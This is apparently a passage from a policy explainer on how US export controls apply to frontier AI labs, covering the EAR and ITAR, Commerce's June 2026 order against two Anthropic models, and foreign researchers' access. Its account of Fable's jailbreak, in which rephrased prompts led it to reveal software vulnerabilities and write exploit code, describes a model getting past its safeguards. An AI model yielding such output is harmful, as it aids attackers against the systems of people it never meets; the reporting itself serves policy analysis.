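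The Pentagon's cost estimate leaves out even more, because it treats the cost of reducing foreign influence as outside the scope of the rule. It puts the cost of having bidders confirm their disclosures at $168,534 a year, or about $22 per bidder. For a lab that had to add an outside director or move its computing out of a foreign data centre, the estimate would exclude nearly the whole cost.

### Would it apply to the labs?

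At first, most of what the labs sell to the Pentagon would probably fall under the exemption for commercial products and services. An ordinary business subscription to Claude or ChatGPT should qualify even if the Pentagon spends $50 million on it, but a model that a lab trains specially for military planners might not.

Judging by the Pentagon's own reasoning, the exemption may not be very secure. In explaining the rule, the Pentagon argues that leaving out commercial purchases altogether would undermine the purpose of the law, because the risk comes from who owns a company and has little to do with what the company sells. That argument fits a frontier lab very well. If the senior official who can lift the exemption applied this reasoning consistently, any large contract that gave a lab's model access to sensitive military data could lose the exemption.

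A lab could also come under the rule as a subcontractor. Cloud marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the Pentagon bought Claude through one of these companies under a covered contract, and Anthropic's part exceeded $5 million, the cloud company would have to confirm that Anthropic was eligible before giving it the work. The cloud company would therefore have a reason to prefer a model from a lab with no foreign investors.

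The prototype agreements that the Pentagon made with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in mid-2025 probably fall outside the rule. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, far above the threshold, but they are "other transaction" agreements, which aren't subject to most procurement regulations. The proposal would amend those regulations and doesn't mention such agreements. The Pentagon could still write the same conditions into a new agreement, and a lab that moved from a prototype agreement to an ordinary contract could come under the rule.

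The change might be modest for SpaceX, which already deals with DCSA because it has classified contracts. It would matter most to a lab that sells the Pentagon unclassified services and has never had to explain its foreign investors to DCSA. If that lab were ineligible when a contract came up for renewal, the Pentagon couldn't extend the contract.

The proposal had drawn only 36 comments by 12 July, six days after the deadline, although it could affect tens of thousands of companies. CODSIA's doubts about whether DCSA has enough staff seem well founded, because a company's eligibility would depend on DCSA processing its file. Until the Pentagon issues the final rule, which Covington expected by the end of 2026, a lab with no clearance and no plans to get one can take Gulf money without asking DCSA, although it may still face a CFIUS review.

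## When is an AI model, or its output, subject to export control?

Most of what a frontier lab makes comes under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether or not the lab has a clearance. As of December 2026, most of it needs no licence for most destinations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are much stricter, but they apply only to items closely connected to a weapon or another military item. A model's answers are the hardest case, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody at the lab has seen.

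| What the lab releases | When the ITAR apply | When the EAR apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They hold technical data on a military item, or the lab adapted the model for one | In other cases, unless the lab has published them |
| Training code | The lab wrote or adapted it for a military item | In other cases, unless the lab has published it |
| Technical know-how | People need it to design, make, operate or repair a military item | It concerns any other item and isn't public |
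| Model outputs | The answer contains technical data that isn't in the public domain | The answer contains other technology that isn't public |
| Help for a military customer | The customer is foreign and the help concerns a military item | The help conveys controlled technology or supports certain weapons or intelligence work |

### Weights, code and know-how

A lab has to check the ITAR first. If its model has no specific link to the US Munitions List, the lab moves on to the Commerce Control List. A letter in each entry's code on that list shows the kind of item. "D" means software, and "E" means technology, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

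Weights don't fit neatly under either letter. A computer needs them to run the model, as it needs software, but they also hold what the model has learned. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and BIS, which runs the EAR, chose "E", the letter for technology, when it wrote a control for weights in 2025. The choice matters inside the United States because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

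Most weights aren't on the list under either letter, so they are EAR99. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that existing controls on AI software covered only niche closed models. In 2020, for example, BIS controlled software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Ordinary training code that the lab hasn't published is also EAR99.

A lab can export know-how without transferring a file. A researcher who explains to a friend in Toronto how to stop a training run from failing has probably exported technology, but that technology is EAR99 and needs no licence for Canada. The same researcher would have a real problem if they described the design of the lab's own AI chip, because technology for making advanced chips is on the Commerce Control List.

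An exporter still needs a licence to send an EAR99 item to an embargoed country such as Iran, to a blacklisted company, or for a prohibited use such as building missiles. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that an exporter that sees signs of such a use must resolve its suspicions before going ahead. BIS can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something that would otherwise not require one. It used this power against Anthropic in June 2026.

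### Published information and open weights

The EAR don't cover information or software that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, apart from a few exceptions such as some encryption code. Posting it on a public website is enough to qualify, which is why open weights have usually not been controlled. A lab can post its weights without a licence even though people in China can then download them. If the lab instead emailed the weights privately to one customer in China without publishing them, it would be exporting an item subject to the EAR.

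A lab's weights probably wouldn't count as published if the lab gave them only to approved researchers who promised not to share them.

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese research institutions with ties to the People's Liberation Army used Meta's openly released Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but he argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Officials could in principle require a licence before publication. According to Vagle (2026) in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, that would raise a free-speech problem because it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

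The ITAR exclusion for the public domain is narrower. It depends on specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research, so posting something on a website may not be enough. Leaking technical data doesn't remove it from control either. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that an improper disclosure may itself be a violation.

Both regimes also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the EAR, a company's research can qualify if its researchers are free to publish the results and intend to. A lab's paper on how neural networks store facts would usually qualify, but a method for training its next model that it keeps secret would not, even if the science behind it is basic. Under the ITAR, the research must take place at an American university or similar institution,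 so a private lab can't rely on the exclusion.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS (2025) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion to control the most advanced closed weights. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering closed models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. The licence requirement applied worldwide, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

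The rule had large exceptions. It did not cover open weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed the threshold. A strong new open model could therefore free several closed ones from control. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could also use a licence exception to send covered weights anywhere except countries under an American arms embargo, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. They would have had to meet strict security conditions to store the most advanced weights abroad. For example, OpenAI could probably have put its weights in a secure data centre in London without applying for a licence, but it couldn't have sent them to Beijing.

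The threshold measured the computation used to train a model rather than what the model could do, so a lab with better training methods could build a more dangerous model and stay below it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Many accounts nevertheless say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order against Anthropic. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

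By then BIS had already tried once to formally remove the weights control. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally removed the control only on 19 November 2026, in a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

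For 18 months, a company could break a control that the government had promised not to enforce. After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that sent covered weights abroad without a licence in the summer of 2025 could in theory face a penalty until the summer of 2030. A penalty seems very unlikely, because the company could cite Commerce's press release. Most American labs could have used the licence exception anyway.

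No new entry for weights has replaced 4E091, so a lab's closed weights are EAR99 again, however much computing went into them, unless a narrower entry covers them. BIS can still restrict one lab's model by letter, which is much faster than amending the list but gives other labs less idea of what to expect. The November rule covers advanced chips, which need a licence if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

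Labs with offices abroad may not find clearer rules there. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that international export-control standards are open to interpretation when applied to algorithms, training data and models, and that many governments are unsure how to apply them.

### Military data and military uses

A military customer doesn't by itself bring a model under the ITAR. A standard chatbot that the navy uses to summarise emails is the same product that a bank would use. The classification can change if the lab trains the model on technical data about weapons or adapts it for a weapon.

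If a small Texas lab trains a model on unclassified drawings of a missile, the finished weights may themselves be technical data, because they could hold information that people need to make or repair the missile. Friling Law takes a similar view of datasets that reflect a weapon's performance or come from simulations of controlled missions. The lab could argue that nobody can extract the drawings from the weights, but relying on that argument without asking the State Department would be a big risk. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the army's annual leave rules has learned from military data but contains nothing covered by the ITAR.

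A model's purpose can bring it under the ITAR even if all of its training data is public. If a lab fine-tunes a vision model on news photographs of tanks so that an armed drone can choose its targets, the lab has made software for a weapon. Friling Law reports that the State Department often looks at whether the AI has a uniquely military purpose, whether the developer optimised it for the battlefield, and how deeply it is built into the larger system.

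If a contractor installs an unmodified general model in a missile, the missile is still a defence article, including the copy of the model inside it. But this shouldn't change the classification of the copies on the lab's own servers. For many items, control under the ITAR depends on whether a company "specially designed" them for military use, and the definition excludes software developed for general purposes. A lab could therefore sell its general model around the world and restrict only the copies installed in missiles.

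This works only if the lab keeps the two apart. Under the ITAR, a defence article stays controlled even after a company builds it into a civilian product. If the Texas lab added the missile drawings to the training data for its next general model, the State Department might treat that whole model as a defence article. The lab would then need authorisation to show the weights to a foreign researcher or copy them to a server in London. For a frontier lab with customers and staff from many countries, these restrictions could easily cost more than a fine.

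Only help for foreigners counts as a defence service, so a lab's engineers can help the US Air Force tune a targeting model without the State Department's approval. They would need approval to give the same help to Japan's air force, or to a French engineer at an American contractor, even if they shared no files and relied only on published papers. The EAR have no such general rule, but they restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies.

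A lab that can't tell which regime applies can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" decision.

### Controlled information on request

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that labs may already be exporting controlled information through their chatbots. For example, a user in Shanghai might ask an American model to write missile guidance software and get working code. A missile company would need a licence to email that user the same code, and almost certainly wouldn't get one. Both regimes define controlled information by its content, so it shouldn't matter that a model wrote it.

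The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, tested whether AI models could produce technical data controlled under the ITAR. It worked with an expert who used to assess for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List.

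This is decent evidence that the problem exists, but not of how serious it is. The institute didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, and it has kept the categories secret to avoid guiding misuse, so outsiders can't check its judgement. A wrong answer might still fall under the rules, but it would be much less useful to a foreign army.

**Who is the exporter?** The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that this is the lab, at least when it runs its own closed model. The lab decides who gets access and what safeguards to build, and a user in Shanghai is the recipient. Responsibility is less clear when another company builds an app on the lab's model, since both companies have some control over what the user receives.

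Khawam and Schnabel's argument seems stronger than the reply a lab could make, that it only rents out a tool and the user makes the information. BIS has treated providing computing power as outside the EAR since 2009, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But someone who rents a server has to bring their own software and expertise, while a chatbot supplies much of the expertise. BIS has also let foreigners use software on American servers without a licence only if they couldn't download it and didn't receive controlled technology by using it. The missile code would fail that condition. However, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on outputs when Khawam and Schnabel wrote.

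**What must the lab know?** Civil liability is strict, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the lab knew. A lab could therefore be penalised for an answer that none of its staff had seen, and showing that the user had tricked the model wouldn't automatically excuse it. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. Knowledge also matters for information that isn't on a control list. For example, an answer about ordinary machine tools might be a violation only if the lab knew, or had good reason to know, that the user worked on a prohibited weapons programme.

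A lab doesn't break the rules just because its model could write missile code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS's position is that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. A release requires an actual answer that reaches a foreign person.

Many model answers fall outside export control because the information in them is already public. If a model only repeats what is in a published textbook, that information is public even though the chatbot has sent it to just one person. The ITAR also exclude general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so a model can explain how radar works to anyone.

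Khawam and Schnabel are more worried about answers that go beyond the published sources. A model might combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has written down, or work out a missing step. Sending such an answer privately to one user doesn't publish it. This argument is strong when the design is new, but much weaker when the model has only reorganized public facts. In cases between these, a lab may have no practical way to tell which kind of answer its model has given, because it would have to search everything ever published. An answer taken from a website might also be uncontrolled under the EAR but controlled under the ITAR, because the ITAR defines the public domain more narrowly.

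Labs can't comply just by having the model check each answer, because the need for a licence depends on the user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. Sending some information to a Canadian in Canada may require no licence, but giving the same information to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export. A lab could instead block whole subjects, such as aerospace engineering, but it would lose many students and engineers as customers, perhaps to Chinese models without the same restrictions.

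Khawam and Schnabel want the government to concentrate on the most dangerous fields and to consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers. That seems sensible, since a rule against every controlled answer would be impossible to follow. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, also argue that export rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk from them. For example, a lab that tests its model's safeguards by asking it dangerous questions about viruses might be unable to share the answers with a foreign expert who could judge them.

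### Licences and penalties

A company that makes defence articles must register with the State Department even if it never exports any. It needs authorisation to export them to nearly every country, although there are exemptions for Canada and, since 2024, for approved users in Australia and the United Kingdom. The department's policy is to refuse licences for China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

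The Commerce Department is more flexible and doesn't refuse every licence application, even for China. In January 2026, BIS began considering direct exports of some less powerful AI chips to China case by case, according to the Compute Law Blog.

The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474 under the EAR and about $1.27 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction in either case if that is more. A wilful violation of either can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The government can also take away a company's right to export, which might be the worst penalty for a lab that earns much of its revenue abroad.

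Large cases involve many violations. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2024 the defence contractor RTX agreed to pay $200 million over hundreds of ITAR violations. A chatbot could give hundreds of unlawful answers very quickly. If each were a separate violation, a thousand answers could in theory cost a lab $374 million under the EAR or $1.27 billion under the ITAR.

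Penalties are usually far below the maximum, and both agencies are more lenient with companies that report their own violations. The agencies would have to rely heavily on such reports from AI labs, because outsiders can rarely see what a chatbot has told a particular user.

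## What happened when Washington barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for all customers worldwide. Commerce restored some organisations' access on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

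### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards might therefore have a very capable hacking tool.

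Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable after the launch. Its researchers got the model to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). In one case Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo. The administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

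A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. Until further notice, the company had to apply for an individual licence before it exported either model, transferred it within a foreign country, or released it to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy of the letter and described it in an article carried by News Times (2026).

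In theory, Anthropic could have applied for licences to keep the models running. But individual licences suit an exporter that knows its buyers, and Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Blocking users in other countries wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and a chatbot company can't easily tell a Brazilian student in Boston from an American customer.

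Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Customers could still use its other models. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Why officials said they acted

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the government's case came mostly from officials and their allies. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable, or get past its safeguards. He said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. He described the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

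Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said the government had provided only verbal evidence.

That first statement didn't mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. By then the company had run the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but the government had access to most of these models and could have checked it fairly easily.

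According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government had also expressed concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. If access by China-linked groups was the main concern, better safeguards on Fable would have helped little, because Mythos's partners already had the less restricted version.

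### Two weeks of negotiation

Anthropic and the government held intense daily talks. Meanwhile, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce to explain the order, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether rival models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by 26 June.

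On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the Mythos licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

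The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable, which was built for the public. This makes some sense if the government mainly wanted to know who the users were, since it could approve a list of Mythos users but not the whole public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passes those to an older model. Anthropic says that researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both the old and the new safeguards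 extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why Fable had to be offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic also promised the government several things:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before release
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
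- staff and computing power for joint security research
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presents these as commitments that build on earlier cooperation, not as conditions for lifting the order. But Lutnick mentioned the company's promise to work with the government on standards and releases in his second letter, so the promises probably helped get the order lifted. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos.

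### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to ask for public comments first. When BIS adds an item to the Commerce Control List, by contrast, it publishes a rule that applies to every exporter.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they often come before a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was broader because it covered every foreign person rather than specific buyers.

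Other labs can't learn much from a confidential letter to a competitor. Outsiders found out about this order because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk. But it is hard to see why this rule should stop an ordinary person in Canada from using a chatbot. The government's best answer is probably that a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as an ordinary user.

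The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR. The section allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they said this section requires. If it hadn't, the order would have to rest mainly on the military intelligence rule.

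### Does using a model export anything?

People who use Fable send a prompt to a data centre, where the model runs, and get back an answer. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only if an answer counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it doesn't, because the user can't see the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release.

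BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. The House evidently thought BIS needed the extra power, though a court might give that view little weight because only one chamber had passed the bill.

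Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model through its answers. In "distillation", a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is convincing for a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, but less so for a lab that sends millions of carefully chosen prompts. Commerce could have written a narrower order to target that kind of use.

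**What is the model required for?** Information counts as technology only in relation to some other item. The 2018 law says it must be "necessary" for that item, and Mayer Brown notes that the EAR use "required" instead. A blueprint for a chipmaking machine is clearly necessary to build it. Lutnick's letter doesn't identify any item that Fable or Mythos is necessary for. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word is weak evidence that the rule was meant for chatbots.

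Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat some of the models' answers as technology. For example, a working exploit might be necessary to use controlled software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models themselves, and therefore every answer, even those about cooking and tax returns. It also applied before anyone had asked for an exploit, and BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release.

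The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably releases technology. An employee who only chatted with Fable was in much the same legal position as a customer.

Other laws don't fit the order much better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

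Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left the company with much less relief to seek from the court.

### Was the government right to act?

The best argument for the order is that a government can't take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer thinks critics underestimate it. If officials had spent a month testing Fable, a foreign intelligence service could have spent the same month looking for weaknesses in American power stations. A credible company had reported a jailbreak, the model's maker had described its hacking abilities as extraordinary, and, by the officials' account, the maker had refused to pause. Taking a commercial product offline for a few weeks could be a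 small sacrifice in those circumstances.

Anthropic's reply depends on what foreign users could already do with other models. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, a foreign spy lost nothing when Fable became unavailable. The loss did hurt defenders, including allied countries that had been using the models for cybersecurity. A group of security experts urged the government to reverse its decision. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier lab could release a new one.

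Anthropic's tests don't completely answer the government's concern, because they cover only what Amazon's researchers found in the first few days. Someone else might have found a much broader jailbreak, and Anthropic itself had said that researchers probably would eventually. But this was just as true on 1 July, when Fable came back with a fix for one technique. The possibility of a broader jailbreak is therefore a much better argument for a short pause for testing than for a licence requirement with no end date. It also doesn't explain why nationality should matter so much, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

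Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Amazon's report gave officials a real reason to look at Fable, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too.

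### What the labs changed

On 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limited release, which OpenAI described as a short-term step. OpenAI had complained that the government's reviews weren't sustainable. No public export order forced it to limit the release, but it had just watched Anthropic lose two models and presumably took the request very seriously.

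Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under their draft, the score depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion reflects Anthropic's side of the argument. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the technique in Amazon's report would score low, because weaker models could do the same things. If the government adopted this scale, it would find an order like the one in June harder to justify.

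Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks through a new programme and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In a version Reuters saw earlier that month, Anthropic described the June order and warned that similar government actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation, whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

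The public version of the prospectus goes further and warns that future restrictions could last longer or cover more models, according to the summary in *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It also says that deemed-export rules may apply to Anthropic's technology and source code. Companies have good legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expects another order.

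Anthropic says that its export compliance measures haven't always worked, that outsiders have got around its controls, and that it has voluntarily reported some violations. The summary doesn't give the number of violations or link them to the June order.

### Has it happened again?

By early December, no second order of this kind had become public. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to tell investors about another one before its listing. Another lab could have received one without announcing it, because "is informed" letters are confidential, but it would struggle to hide an order that took a popular model offline.

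BIS hasn't turned the June order into a general rule, and its November rule didn't add a licence requirement for using a model. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List, once it had identified the technical features that made a model dangerous. Other labs would then at least know which models were covered.

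## Could foreign researchers still work on frontier models?

As of December 2026, most foreign researchers at American labs can work on frontier models without an export licence. The Commerce Control List doesn't cover ordinary model weights or training code, so the deemed-export rule rarely stops a lab from showing them to an employee on a visa. The rule mainly affects staff who design AI chips or test whether models can provide information about weapons. But the June order on Fable and Mythos cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from both models overnight, and the Commerce Department could send another lab a similar letter at any time.

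### From passport to licence

Before a lab shows an employee something sensitive, it has to take these steps:

1. Check whether the employee is a foreign person. Citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum aren't. A researcher who has spent ten years in California on work visas is.
2. Check whether the EAR or the ITAR cover the material.
3. Find out which country or countries the law links the employee to.
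4. Check whether sending the material to those countries would need a licence, and whether an exception applies.
5. If the lab needs a licence, get it first, and keep the employee away from the material until then.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a lab can release technology just by letting a foreign person see something that reveals it, which could include a whiteboard in a shared office.

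A foreign engineer can maintain a server that stores encrypted files if the encryption is end-to-end and meets government standards, and if she doesn't have the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run or train it, so encryption doesn't help foreign engineers who do that work.

Giving a foreign engineer a password is riskier for a lab under the ITAR than under the EAR. The EAR requires authorisation if the lab knows that sharing the password would lead to an unauthorised release, whereas the ITAR requires it if the password could let her see technical data, even if she never uses the password.

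The two regimes also determine nationality differently. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, give the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen and is treated as British even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

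The ITAR count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residence, according to the text on Lexaris, a legal database. The State Department proposed in February 2022 to stop counting citizenships that people had given up, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the Lexaris text still includes them.

### Three researchers

A hypothetical lab designs its own advanced AI chips, has a contract involving unclassified missile drawings, and employs three people who aren't American citizens.

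| Employee | Ordinary model weights | Chip designs (EAR) | Missile drawings (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa | No licence | Probably no licence | Needs authorisation |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | No licence | Needs a licence | State Department policy is to refuse |
| Chinese-born green-card holder | No licence | No licence | No licence |

**The Canadian** has few problems under the EAR, which require very few licences for Canada. The ITAR exemption for Canada is mainly for trade with Canadian companies and agencies, so it may not cover an employee in San Francisco.

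A researcher's past citizenship could matter a lot. If she was a Chinese citizen before she moved to Toronto and became Canadian, the EAR treat her as Canadian, but the ITAR treat her as both Canadian and Chinese. China doesn't recognise dual citizenship, so she probably lost her Chinese citizenship when she became Canadian, but the ITAR still count it.

A Chinese citizen working at a lab can read the training code, open the weights and run experiments on its next model, but needs a licence to see controlled chip designs. They will almost certainly never see missile drawings, which fall under the ITAR. In the version of the ITAR on FindLaw, current to January 2025, China, like Iran and North Korea, is one of eight countries with a policy of denial and no listed exceptions. The State Department clarified its policy-of-denial provisions in September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell &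 Moring, so a lab should check the latest wording.

If someone shows him the drawings by mistake, the lab probably has to tell the State Department immediately. Reporting a violation is usually voluntary, but it is required for transfers to these countries.

A foreign researcher's employer can matter as much as his nationality. The FAQs discuss an Indian on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist. An American firm needs a licence to share even uncontrolled proprietary technology with him, because he still works for that organisation. If he had left it, the firm could have treated him like any other Indian. A lab could therefore need a licence to show its ordinary unpublished code to a visiting researcher on leave from a blacklisted Chinese university.

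Under export controls, a green-card holder can see everything a citizen can, including missile drawings. He can't take the drawings to Shanghai on his laptop, because that would be an ordinary export, and he still can't get a normal personnel clearance.

The immigration queue therefore strongly affects who can do controlled work. Congress limits how many green cards go to people born in any one country each year, so Chinese-born researchers often wait years longer than Canadian-born ones. Two colleagues with the same job and loyalties could have different access for most of that time.

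### Getting a licence

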